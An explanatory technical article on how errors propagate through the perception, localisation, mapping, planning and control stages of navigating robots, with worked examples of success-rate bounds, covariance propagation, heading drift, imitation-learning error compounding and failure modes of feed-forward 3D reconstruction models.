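# How errors build up from perception to movement in robots and embodied AI agents

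## How a robot gets from camera images to movement

Robot navigation means moving a machine through a space to a goal using its own sensors. Most navigating robots do this in a chain of computing stages, each using the output of the one before it. Many embodied AI agents (AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body) work the same way. An early mistake, such as estimating that a wall is half a metre farther away than it is, can therefore carry through the later stages and cause a collision. Engineers call this error propagation. Some errors grow along the way, and later stages absorb others.

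For example, someone in a living room asks a home robot to fetch a mug from the kitchen. The robot has wheels, an arm and one colour camera, but no map of the flat. It must find the kitchen, recognise the mug, drive up to it, grasp it and bring it back.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into perception, decision and control layers. Tracing an error requires a finer division into depth and 3D reconstruction, localisation, mapping, goal recognition, path planning and control. A hand-off is the point where one stage passes its result to the next, or where the robot changes from one subtask to another. For example, when a robot stops driving and starts reaching for a mug, the arm has to reach from where the wheels actually stopped, even if that isn't the planned position.

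### The six stages

An ordinary camera image records a colour for each pixel but no distance. The first stage estimates these distances to produce a depth map, which software converts into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces in view. A tutorial for Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, does this with a USB camera and a depth-estimation network, then adds the points to the map that the robot uses to avoid obstacles. The tutorial's settings discard points less than 20 centimetres above the floor to keep out reflections and noise, but they would also discard the points from a shoe lying in the hall.

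Feed-forward reconstruction models predict depth, camera poses (positions and orientations) and 3D points from a set of images in one or a few passes. The model in *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accepts from one to several hundred images. It places everything in the first camera's coordinate frame and normalises the scale, because images alone do not determine size. A doll's house and a real house can produce the same pictures. The mug robot has to move real distances in metres, so it needs either a network trained to predict those distances or another sensor that supplies the scale.

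VGGT also estimates its own uncertainty for each depth map, but that estimate is often not passed on. In the Nav2 tutorial, for example, each point carries only a position and, optionally, a colour. Ma and colleagues observe that modules rarely pass uncertainty on explicitly, so a robot may act on a poor guess as quickly as on a good one.

Localisation is the estimation of the robot's own pose from images or laser scans, wheel rotation and, if available, a map. The simplest method, odometry, adds up small movements, so small errors add up too. The growing gap between the estimated and the true pose is called drift. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual remedy, loop closure, in which the robot recognises a place it visited before and uses the match to correct its estimated route and map. According to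 the paper, a robot without loop closure interprets the world as an endless corridor. When the mug robot returned through the living-room door, for example, its map would show a second door.

This robot starts without a map, so it needs its pose to build one and a map to correct its pose. Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, estimates both together from the sensor data. Every later step depends on these estimates. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) noted in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that path following and low-level control usually assume perfect localisation.

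Mapping uses the pose to place each 3D point on a floor plan. *AERR-Nav* (2026), a method for finding objects in unfamiliar buildings, is typical. It turns depth into a point cloud and projects the cloud from above onto an occupancy map, a grid whose cells are marked occupied, free or unknown. A boundary between free and unknown cells is a frontier, and a robot explores by driving to frontiers. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Saravanan, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ranks frontiers by dividing the size of each by its distance plus one, which favours large frontiers nearby.

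A cell can be marked occupied when it is free (a false obstacle) or free when it is occupied (false free space). A path planner searches whatever grid it receives, including any wrong cells, so a false obstacle can block an open doorway, and false free space can produce a route through a table leg.

The grid shows walls and floor, and no mugs. Goal recognition takes the camera image and the request and puts out a position on the map. Martinez Fajardo, Pueyo and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Navigation Goals*, set out the steps. A vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, returns a box around the requested object. Software takes the pixel at the centre of the box, looks up the smallest valid depth in a small square around it, and subtracts a margin so that the robot stops short of the object. Camera geometry then gives the object's sideways distance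 X from the camera's line of sight:

X = (p − c) × d / f

Here p and c are the horizontal positions of the chosen pixel and the image centre, d is the depth, and f is the focal length in pixels. Finally, the robot uses its pose to convert the point from the camera's frame to the map's.

Errors in depth, heading and focal length all shift the mug's estimated position. In an invented example, the mug appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre at a depth of 3 metres, and the focal length is 500 pixels. Without the stopping margin, the mug's position is 60 centimetres to the right. If the depth network estimates 3.3 metres instead, the estimated position moves 30 centimetres back and 6 centimetres further to the right, which could put it inside the kitchen wall. If the depth is right but the estimated heading is off by 5 degrees, the position is wrong by about 27 centimetres. Saravanan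 and colleagues report that their simulated camera had a focal length of 530.5 pixels while their code used 462.1, which places every object about 15% too far to the side.

Choosing the smallest depth makes the measurement more likely to fall on the mug rather than the wall behind it. But if part of a chair back is in front of the mug and inside the same small square, the robot will measure the distance to the chair instead.

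A path planner takes the map, the robot's current pose and the goal, and returns a path. In Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the map is a costmap, which is an occupancy map with extra costs in the cells around obstacles to keep the robot's body away from them. The planner also needs the robot's outline, given as a circle or a polygon. The path is useful only if the cells marked free are actually free and the robot is where the path begins.

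The controller turns the path into velocity commands, using a small local map around the robot. At each update, many controllers simulate the robot a short way ahead to find a feasible movement. In *WildOS* (2026), an object-search system on the four-legged robot Spot, Nav2 sends the velocity commands to Spot's own base controller. Martinez Fajardo and colleagues state that they assume a working low-level controller. That assumption fails when a wheel slips on the kitchen tiles, and odometry based on wheel turns then records movement that didn't occur.

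### Movement decides what the robot sees next

The slipping wheel sends an error from the last stage back to the second. The chain is a loop, because each movement changes where the camera takes its next image. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop formally. At each time step, the robot is in a state (its position and heading) that determines what it observes. It chooses an action based on the instruction and its observations so far. The next state depends on that action, the old state and a random disturbance from slipping or collisions, and it determines the next observation.

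In the system that Saravanan and colleagues built, the map affects the robot's route, and the route determines which images the object detector receives. The detector needs 5 to 10 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, so during exploration it runs only after the robot has travelled more than 1.5 metres since the last detection. If the map wrongly shows an obstacle in the kitchen doorway, the robot explores the bedroom instead, and even a good detector never receives an image of the mug in the kitchen.

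A loop can also reduce errors. The same system keeps a list of labelled objects, and when it detects a "mug" within half a metre of one already on the list, it averages the new position with the earlier ones. A fifth sighting therefore moves the stored position only a fifth of the way towards the new one. Averaging reduces errors that vary from view to view, but not an error that all five views share, such as one caused by a wrong focal length when the camera sees the mug from the same direction each time. If a sighting is more than half a metre from the stored position, the system adds it to the list as a second mug.

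### Scores for the parts and for the whole

Researchers often test a stage alone, against known correct answers. The result is a component score.

Relative depth error is the gap between predicted and true depth at each pixel, divided by the true depth and averaged over all pixels. A few large errors weigh heavily in this average, as *Depth Pro 2* (2026) points out. By default, *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reconstruction models, first multiplies the predictions by a common factor to match the true scale. A network that places everything at half its real distance then has an error of zero, but a robot using its raw output would brake for a wall 2 metres away as though it were 1 metre away. For models that predict in metres, *SpatialBench* also reports the error without this correction.

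Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. *Exploring Bottlenecks in VLM-LLM Navigation* (Xia, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 3D boxes around objects, using volume instead of area. If the predicted box is the same size as the true one but shifted sideways by half its width, the IoU is one third.

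Absolute trajectory error measures localisation accuracy. *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022) gives its usual definition as the root-mean-square distance between the true and estimated camera positions, after shifting, turning and scaling the estimated route to fit the true one as closely as possible. The score captures long-term drift, but according to *VOCA* (2026), a study of motion estimation from video, a few moments of poor estimation can dominate it. The fitting also removes any constant offset from the score, but a robot aiming for a doorway would still be affected by that offset.

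Whole-task success is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the complete task. Papers usually report it as the success rate, which depends on how they define success. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) divides successful missions by all missions, using each test's own definition of success. Anderson and colleagues recommended counting an attempt as successful only if the robot signals that it is done and, by default, is within two body widths of the goal, measured along a path it could travel. Wang and colleagues give 3 metres as the typical limit in tests where robots follow directions in ordinary language, so a robot can pass such a test without picking up the object it was sent to find.

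Success weighted by path length (SPL) accounts for detours. A failed attempt scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. SPL is the average of these scores over all attempts. An SPL of 0.5 can mean that the robot reached half of its goals by the shortest path, or all of them by paths twice as long as necessary.

### Three designs in use in 2026

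The robot built by Saravanan and colleagues uses separate programs to perform SLAM, choose frontiers and detect objects, and it uses Nav2 to plan and drive. An engineer can inspect what any stage passes to the next, such as the depth map, the grid or the goal position, and compare it with the room.

A single-network policy has no such hand-offs. One trained network receives the images and the instruction and outputs actions, such as a short step forward, a turn, or the next few points of a route. Researchers call this an end-to-end policy, and Wang and colleagues call it monolithic. Errors can still build up from one action to the next, a risk Wang and colleagues note for long routes, so one has to look for them across the sequence of actions instead of at the hand-offs.

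The third design keeps most of the old stages and adds a language model or vision-language model that directs them. Xia and colleagues study a version in which a slow language model plans using a record of the objects seen so far, and a fast navigator carries out the plan using coordinates and boxes. In *LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (2026), a robot stores the directions on signboards at corridor junctions, a language model reasons over the stored map, and a separate controller keeps the robot off the walls. Once the robot has parsed a sign, its reading stays available to the model for the rest of the run, and a misreading would too. In Martinez Fajardo and colleagues' robot, a vision-language model interprets the request and picks out the target, and Nav2 drives the robot.

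Suppose the mug robot has good parts. Its depth error is a few per cent, its position estimate is accurate to within a few centimetres, its detector finds nearly every mug in the test images, and its controller stays close to the planned path. Multiplying the parts' success rates gives a first estimate of how often the robot will bring the mug, but this estimate depends on conditions that may not hold in the loop.

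## How errors combine along a chain of stages

If a task needs every stage to succeed, one failed stage is enough to fail the task. The stage-conditional success of a stage is the share of attempts that pass it, counted only among those that passed every earlier stage. Whole-task success W is the product of these rates:

W = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts. It finds the kitchen in 90, recognises the mug in 81 of those, and grasps it in 54 of those. The success rates for the three stages are 90%, 90% and 67%, and their product is the overall success rate, 54%. This holds exactly, whatever caused the failures, because each rate includes only the attempts that reached that stage. In *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a simulated robot leaves a building, travels outdoors, goes back indoors and finds an object. One agent's four rates were 45%, 80%, 52% and 21%, which multiply to about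 4%.

Each stage's success rate depends on where one stage ends and the next begins. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) counts failures at a stage only among attempts that reached it, but it rarely lists picking up an object as a separate stage, so a stage for placing one object relative to another usually includes grasping, carrying and releasing. Splitting that stage into smaller ones would give each a higher success rate, but the product of those rates would equal the original stage's rate.

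### The range that component scores allow

Engineers who have not yet run the whole chain often have only component scores, so they usually estimate the chain's success rate by multiplying those scores. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) does this for a demonstration in which a humanoid opened doors, searched rooms and cleared a blocked doorway. Even if each behaviour had worked 90% of the time, which they did not, the full demonstration would have worked less than half the time (seven behaviours at 90% give about 48%). The final demonstration succeeded, probably because the team had carefully set up and tested the starting conditions, which raised the chance of success well above the estimate.

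Multiplying component scores is right only if each stage does as well on its predecessor's real output as it did in its own test. Suppose for now that every stage keeps its score inside the robot. Four stages each do their job in 95 of 100 attempts, so each fails in 5. If all the failures fall on different attempts, 20 attempts fail and whole-task success is 80%. If they all fall on the same 5 attempts, it is 95%. Nothing outside this range is possible. For stages with failure rates f₁ to fₙ, the general rule is:

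max(0, 1 − (f₁ + … + fₙ)) ≤ W ≤ the lowest success rate of any stage

If four stages each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of the time. This is close to the lower limit of 80% because rare, independent failures seldom coincide. With ten such stages, the limits are 50% and 95%, and independent failures give about 60%. An engineer who multiplies component scores underestimates whole-task success by assuming that failures overlap less than they do, but also overlooks errors caused by hand-offs between stages.

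### Shared causes and hand-offs

Failures overlap when they have a common cause. In a dark kitchen, the depth network receives little usable image detail, localisation finds few landmarks, and the detector misses the mug. A glass door can also affect several stages if the depth network measures the wall behind it, the map marks the doorway as free, and localisation treats a reflection as a landmark.

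Suppose the kitchen is dark in 4 of 100 attempts, and all four stages fail in those attempts. In the other 96, each stage fails independently about 1% of the time, so each still succeeds in about 95% of all attempts. Whole-task success is then 92%, compared with 81.5% if all failures were independent. It is higher because the stages' failures often occur in the same attempts, not because the robot is any better. The first stage has a stage-conditional success of 95%, and each later stage has about 99%, because the dark attempts have already failed at the first stage.

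Other conditions bring the result closer to the lower limit. If the depth network fails mainly in bare rooms with blank walls and the detector fails mainly in cluttered ones, their failures rarely coincide, so the combined failure rate is close to the sum of the two.

Researchers can't distinguish these cases from separate scores, so they have to score the stages on the same runs. If a model names the right obstacle in 60% of runs and moves successfully in 50%, for example, it could do both in anywhere from 10% to 50% of runs. *VLAN* (2026), a test of vision-language models on navigation, sorts each run by whether the model named the right obstacle and whether its predicted movement succeeded. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, got both right in 28.9% of runs.

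The same four-way count includes a category for runs where the model named the wrong obstacle but still moved successfully. Such runs don't fit the product rule, which requires every stage to succeed. The mug robot might misjudge the mug's position by 10 centimetres and still grasp it, because a camera on the arm finds it again. If a later stage can correct such errors, whole-task success can exceed the lowest stage score.

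A failure report that lists only one cause per run can also hide errors at other stages, so a reader might expect that fixing the listed stage would have saved the run. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) lists up to three contributing causes for each failed run, since long runs typically fail for several reasons. In its real-world tests, wrong and missed detections made up 60% of the listed causes.

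Hand-offs change the success rates of the stages themselves. Suppose that the arm grasps 95% of mugs when the base stands where the test requires, but only 80% from where the base actually stops. If the other three stages keep their 95% rates and failures are independent, whole-task success is 69%, which is below the 80% lower limit calculated from the component scores. Valid limits must be calculated from the stages' success rates inside the robot, which here give a range of 65% to 80%.

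*RAIBO-Wagon* (2026) describes both effects on a legged robot towing a wagon, which completed 34 of 40 runs. The wagon obstructs the robot's sensors, so the system masks part of their data. In sharp turns the wagon swings into view at the side, and all three mapping failures occurred on the courses with the sharpest turns. The masking also left the planning models relying on a raw sensor stream that was sometimes out of date. Their training had not included out-of-date data, and the team attributes the three planning failures to this mismatch. One design decision therefore caused failures in two stages, although the failures did not coincide. Testing the planning models on up-to-date data would not have revealed the problem.

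*Stop to Decide* (2026) reports a smaller discrepancy for a four-legged robot walking an inspection course. Line following succeeded in all 10 trials when tested separately, but in one of 20 full runs the robot found the line again too late near the last obstacle and failed. This could be a hand-off effect, since the robot reached the line after other manoeuvres. It could also be chance, because a stage that fails once in 20 attempts on average would still pass ten trials in a row about 60% of the time.

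A later stage can also succeed more often in the chain than when tested separately. The attempts that reach the grasp may be mostly those in well-lit, tidy kitchens, where the arm may do better than on a deliberately difficult benchmark. A strong early stage can lower the later stages' success rate if it passes on attempts that they can't finish. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to leave a building to find an object outside. The agent that got out most often, in 75% of episodes, found the object in 4%, while another got out in 52% and found it in 8%.

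How stages combine affects safety as well as success rates. Ma and colleagues argue that individually safe actions can combine into an unsafe route, so certifying each stage separately does not establish that the robot as a whole is safe.

### How the size of an error changes

A success rate treats an error as either harmless or fatal. Depth, position and heading errors have a size, and each stage can enlarge or reduce it. For small errors, engineers use this rule:

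Σ_out = J Σ_in Jᵀ + Q

Σ_in is the covariance matrix of the stage's input. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input error (the square of its standard deviation, or typical size), and the other entries measure how much the errors vary together. J, the Jacobian, lists how much each output changes when each input changes by one unit. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and J appears twice because variances are squared quantities. Q is the covariance of the error that the stage itself adds. The result, Σ_out, is the input covariance for the next stage.

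Take the mug's sideways position again, with the mug 3 metres away and 100 pixels off-centre and a focal length of 500 pixels. The sideways position changes by 0.2 metres for each metre of depth error and by 0.6 centimetres for each pixel of error in the box. These two numbers are J. If the typical depth error is 30 centimetres and the typical pixel error is 10 pixels, each contributes 6 centimetres. When the two are independent, their variances add:

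6² + 6² = 72, and √72 ≈ 8.5 centimetres

If rounding the position to a map cell adds an independent error of 3 centimetres, Q is 9, the total variance is 81, and the typical error is 9 centimetres. At 6 metres, the same 10-pixel error would contribute 12 centimetres instead of 6.

The off-diagonal entries can matter as much as the variances. Suppose the box always shifts outwards when the depth is too large, because the box then includes some of the wall behind the mug. The two contributions add directly and give 12 centimetres before rounding. If the box always shifted inwards by the same amount instead, they would cancel. *Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics* (2013), a reissue of work from the 1980s, therefore proposes a "stochastic map" that stores the estimates, their uncertainties and the dependencies between them. For example, if a robot sees two mugs from the same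 wrongly estimated pose, it misplaces both, but its estimate of the distance between them can still be accurate.

In *Robust Stereo Ego-motion for Long Distance Navigation*, Olson, Matthies and colleagues apply the rule to a prototype Mars rover that tracks landmarks with two cameras. They take the covariance of a landmark's position measured before a move and rotate it into the rover's new orientation, so J is the rotation. In place of Q, they add the covariance of the position measured after the move.

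The rule describes random spread. A constant error, such as a depth network always overestimating distance by 10%, also passes through J, but the covariance does not include it.

### Heading errors

A constant heading error of 1 degree moves the robot sideways by about 1.7 centimetres for every metre it drives. A robot 50 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side of a 90-centimetre doorway. If it aims for the middle and follows its estimated heading without correction, it uses up that clearance after about 11.5 metres:

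0.2 / sin(1°) ≈ 11.5 metres

From 3 metres away, the same error puts the robot only 5 centimetres off, and it gets through. A robot that sees the door frame on the way can also correct its course.

Random heading errors combine differently. Suppose that each metre adds a new, independent heading error with standard deviation σ, in radians. After n metres the heading error has a standard deviation of σ√n, because the variances add. The sideways error grows faster, because an error in the first metre turns the whole remaining path while an error in the last metre turns almost none of it. Each heading error therefore counts in proportion to the distance still to go, and the sideways variance is roughly:

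σ² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ σ² × n³ / 3

The square root gives a typical sideways error of σ × n^1.5 / √3. If σ is 0.1 degrees, the error is about 3 centimetres after 10 metres and about 25 centimetres after 40 metres, so it grows eightfold when the distance quadruples. Olson and colleagues derived the same power of 1.5 and saw faster-than-linear growth in simulation. When they added a simulated sensor that measured absolute orientation, such as a compass or sun sensor, the growth became linear.

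Knuth and Barooah (2013) prove in *Error growth in position estimation from noisy relative pose measurements* that the average error and its variance both grow at most linearly with time in the long run, so the power of 1.5 does not hold indefinitely. Once the robot's heading estimate has become nearly random, its estimated steps point in all directions and tend to cancel, so the expected value of its estimated position settles at a point. The average error then depends on how far the robot is from its start, and stays limited if the robot remains in a limited area.

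Both results can guide an engineer, but at different distances. With 0.1 degrees of new error per metre, the typical heading error would reach one radian, about 57 degrees, only after more than 300 kilometres, so the power of 1.5 is the better guide for a robot in a flat. The small-error rule would also fail near one radian, because it approximates a turn as a straight line.

### Thresholds

A path planner makes yes-or-no decisions from measurements, so a small error can change the route more than a large one. Suppose the mug robot's planner requires a gap of 55 centimetres, and the gap between the sofa and the wall is 56. If the map shows the gap as 2 centimetres too narrow, the planner treats it as closed and sends the robot another way, or finds no route. A half-metre error in the position of the living room's far wall might leave the route unchanged.

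The covariance rule works poorly for threshold decisions, such as whether a gap is wide enough to pass through. J is zero away from the threshold, where a small change in the gap's width does not change the route, and undefined at the threshold, where the route jumps. It is more useful to calculate the probability that the measurement error exceeds the margin between the true width and the threshold. Suppose the planner requires 55 centimetres and the true gap is 60 centimetres. If the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the planner wrongly rejects the gap about 16% of the time. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 centimetres reduces this to about 2%. For a gap of 80 centimetres, both probabilities are practically zero. Average depth error is therefore a poor predictor of failures unless the margins along the route are also known.

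Thresholds can absorb errors too, as when Saravanan and colleagues' robot averages sightings that fall within half a metre of a stored object.

*ERA* (2026) measured how much pose error an object-search system could tolerate in 1,000 simulated episodes. The experimenters added random errors to the distance and rotation of every movement and never corrected them. At the lowest noise level, the pose error averaged 10 centimetres and 1.2 degrees by the end of an episode, and success fell from 70.1% to 67.3%. At the highest level, the error averaged 96 centimetres and 11.4 degrees, but the system kept 95% of its original success rate. Success did not fall steadily as the noise increased.

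Some of that unevenness may be chance, since a success rate near 70% over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. But an almost tenfold increase in pose error clearly did not cause a tenfold loss, probably because a robot searching for an object can steer by what it currently sees. If the robot and a nearby chair have the same position error on the map, the direction from one to the other is still right. The result would not apply to a robot returning to a stored position with a 20-centimetre margin.

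### Errors that build up over time

Errors can build up across stages within a second, as when a depth error passes through mapping and planning. The number of stages limits how many times the error can change. Errors also build up over time, because the robot repeats the loop from perception to movement hundreds of times and each movement affects the next image. Buildup over time also affects single-network policies.

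A simple model shows the possible outcomes. At each step, the robot keeps a fraction a of its old error e and adds a new error w:

e_next = a × e + w

Suppose each step adds a new error, w, of 1 centimetre and multiplies the existing error by a. If the robot corrects a tenth of its existing error at each step, a is 0.9, and the total error levels off at 10 centimetres. If it corrects nothing, a is 1, and the error reaches 1 metre after 100 steps. If the existing error grows by 5% at each step, a is 1.05, and the total reaches about 26 metres after the same 100 steps.

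Researchers have studied this problem most formally in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of the network's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as:

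cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

T is the number of steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert encounters. The network has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. A mistake can take it into a situation that never appeared in the demonstrations, where it may make mistakes at all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. For example, if the mug robot learned only from drives down the middle of the hall, one bad turn could bring it close to a wall, where the images are unlike any in its training.

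With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If errors didn't build up, the expected cost would be 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems. They also prove a linear bound, u × T × ε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small. For this bound, however, ε must be the error rate in situations that the learned policy itself reaches, which a test on the expert's recordings doesn't measure.

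Later work reached opposite conclusions for different kinds of action. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the length of a task may do no harm if the network trains with log loss. This loss is larger when the network gave the expert's action a lower probability. It works for choices among separate actions, such as "turn left" or "stop", because a network can learn to match the expert exactly most of the time.

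A steering angle or wheel speed can take any value in a range, so a network might come within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's angle and still never match it exactly. If ε counts every mismatch as an error, this network's ε is 100%, and neither the quadratic bound nor Foster and colleagues' result gives a useful guarantee.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially when a network learns only from an expert's demonstrations. They construct problems in which the network's error is small on the expert's data but larger when it acts, by a factor that grows like 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. After 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. This happens even though the physical system is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away on its own. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the actions that keep one stable can make the other unstable. The network can't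 determine from the demonstrations which system it is controlling.

In a simulation of such a system, standard imitation built up large errors. Sending random commands, or none at all, caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both methods ended up doing better than every learned policy.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it does not establish whether an ordinary robot in a hallway faces one. It also covers only policies whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, apart from random noise that does not depend on the state. This excludes two common methods in robot learning, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, and action chunking, which commits the robot to several actions at a time. In the simulation, diffusion did better than standard imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions improved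 it further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that standard imitation avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations vary widely enough and the expert's actions keep the system stable. For the mug robot, varied demonstrations would include drives that start near the walls or at an angle as well as drives down the middle of the hall.

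## Wrong 3D reconstructions that carry no warning

To predict how an error will grow, an engineer needs to know how uncertain each stage's input is. The first stage, 3D reconstruction, often gives no reliable estimate of the uncertainty in its output. VGGT and similar feed-forward models output a confidence value for the depth at each pixel but none for the camera poses. The depth confidence can also be high when the reconstruction is badly wrong.

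### Matching features or predicting geometry

The older method, structure-from-motion, calculates geometry from points that appear in several images. Suppose the mug robot takes 20 photos of the kitchen. Software finds distinctive spots in each photo, such as the corner of a cupboard door, and matches those that look alike across photos. It uses the matches between two photos to calculate how the camera moved, discards matches that don't fit that movement, and then gives each spot a 3D position. Finally, bundle adjustment shifts all the camera poses and 3D points together until each point, projected back into the photos, lands as close as possible to where the software found it. The remaining gaps, measured in pixels, are a check on the result.

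*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) lists the conditions in which this method fails: blank surfaces, photos that overlap too little, a camera that turns without changing position, and places that look alike. *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* (2025) adds that each step depends on the one before, so a single failure can ruin the whole reconstruction. Errors can therefore build up within the robot's first stage as well as between stages.

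VGGT replaces that chain with one pass through a network of about 1.2 billion parameters. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the network cuts each photo into patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. It also adds a token to each photo for the camera. The tokens go through 24 pairs of layers. In each pair, one layer combines tokens within a photo and the other combines tokens from all the photos. From the camera token, the network calculates nine numbers per photo: four for rotation, three for position and two for the field of view. From the patch tokens, it calculates a depth and a 3D point for every pixel.

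This pass never projects the points back into the photos to check that they agree. The network relies on what it learned from its training scenes, so it can use cues that matching misses. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) describes a test on simulated circles of identical bottles and vases. When light from one side cast shadows that made the views slightly different, VGGT used the shadows, while the classical methods found no reliable matches. When the lighting was symmetric too, every method failed because nothing in the images distinguished the views.

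Wang and colleagues found that combining VGGT's depth maps with its camera poses gives more accurate 3D points than the ones VGGT predicts directly. Their 2026 successor to VGGT, VGGT-Ω, outputs only depth maps and camera parameters. A wrong camera pose for a photo therefore displaces everything visible in it, even if the depth map is perfect.

Pan and colleagues compared feed-forward networks with classical matching on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is the share of image pairs whose relative pose error falls within a threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to a chosen angle. With ten photos of a single object and thresholds up to 30 degrees, the feed-forward model π³ scored 89.9 and a classical pipeline scored 42.1. On high-resolution photos of indoor and outdoor scenes, with thresholds up to 1 degree, π³ scored 13.2, VGGT 8.6 and the classical pipeline 45.6. The networks give better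 rough estimates where matching fails, but they are less precise than matching where it works.

Taking more photos does not reliably close the gap. On tourist photos of landmarks, with angles up to 3 degrees, going from five photos to the full collections raised the classical pipeline's score from 39.6 to 76.9 but lowered π³'s score from 46.2 to 35.2.

### What a wrong reconstruction looks like

In *Spatial Arena*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 23 public datasets and 30 new scenes, including museum halls, stairs, markets and streets. They recorded each new scene by walking through it with a laser scanner and three cameras. On single images, the relative depth error was typically three to four times higher on the new scenes than on the public ones. The lowest error of any model was 4.0% on the public scenes and 14.2% on the new ones.

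The new scenes differ from the public ones in camera tilt. Two of the three cameras were tilted sideways, typically by about 50 degrees. The error of MoGe-3, a leading single-image depth model, was 9.8% on nearly upright images and 23.5% on images tilted by 60 degrees or more. Chen and colleagues infer that the models have learned to rely on the ground being at the bottom of the picture. They compared different images instead of rotating the same one, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. A wheeled robot's main camera usually stays upright, but a camera on its arm tilts as the arm moves.

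Errors also vary with distance. The six best of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely had errors of 11% to 19% between 1 and 5 metres, and 25% to 35% below 1 metre, where a robot reaches for a mug. Beyond 20 metres, all ten placed surfaces too near. On average, the least affected model would put a wall 30 metres away at about 25 metres, and DUSt3R, an early feed-forward model, would put it at about 16. This compression is harder to correct than a wrong scale, because multiplying every depth by the factor that fixes the far wall would push nearby objects too far back.

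A reconstruction at the wrong scale still has the right shapes, so nothing in it looks odd. If the mug robot's model makes the flat 10% too small, a 60-centimetre gap measures 54 centimetres in the model, just under the 55 centimetres that the robot's planner requires.

Stray fragments are pieces of surface where nothing exists. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, VGGT-Ω placed a piece of a barn in the air above the scene. The average distance from its predicted points to the real surface rose to 2.89 metres, although most of the barn was recognisable. In a flat, a robot could mistake a fragment floating in the hall for an obstacle.

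A reconstruction can also merge two places into one. When Pan and colleagues ran π³ on four indoor recordings that each cover several rooms, it laid rooms on top of each other. Its score for angles up to 20 degrees was only about 50. Their own system first filters out pairs of photos that merely look alike, then runs the same π³ on small groups of overlapping photos. It scored between 82 and 97, so the failure arose largely when π³ combined all the photos at once.

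The opposite error splits one object into several. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, gave the language model Gemini a list of objects and their relations built from VGGT's reconstructions, and the list made some answers worse. In the failures the researchers inspected, the most common cause was that VGGT had reconstructed a partly hidden object as several fragments, which the next step counted as separate objects. Errors in the reconstruction caused the decline, since correct 3D information improved the answers on several tasks that depend on depth.

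### Copies of a building at wide viewpoints

Reconstructions of whole buildings can split in the same way. In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took ten images at a time from simulated flights around two city buildings. They widened the arc these images covered from 30 degrees to a full circle, still using ten images, so neighbouring views overlapped less.

They scored each result by its F-score, which combines the share of the predicted surface that lies close to the reference surface with the share of the reference that lies close to the prediction. They fitted each prediction to the reference as one piece, so a misplaced copy of the building counted as an error.

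| Model | Building | Arc of 30° | Arc of 135° | Arc of 180° | Full circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | Toronto building | 77% | 58% | 10% | 24% |
| VGGT | Transamerica Pyramid | 54% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| Pi3X | Toronto building | 86% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Pi3X | Transamerica Pyramid | 75% | 69% | 26% | 15% |
| VGGT-Ω | Toronto building | 81% | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| VGGT-Ω | Transamerica Pyramid | 78% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

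At wide arcs, VGGT and Pi3X, an extension of π³, produced several displaced copies of the same building. Individual façades often remained recognisable, so someone checking one piece at a time could miss the problem. VGGT-Ω produced a single building throughout.

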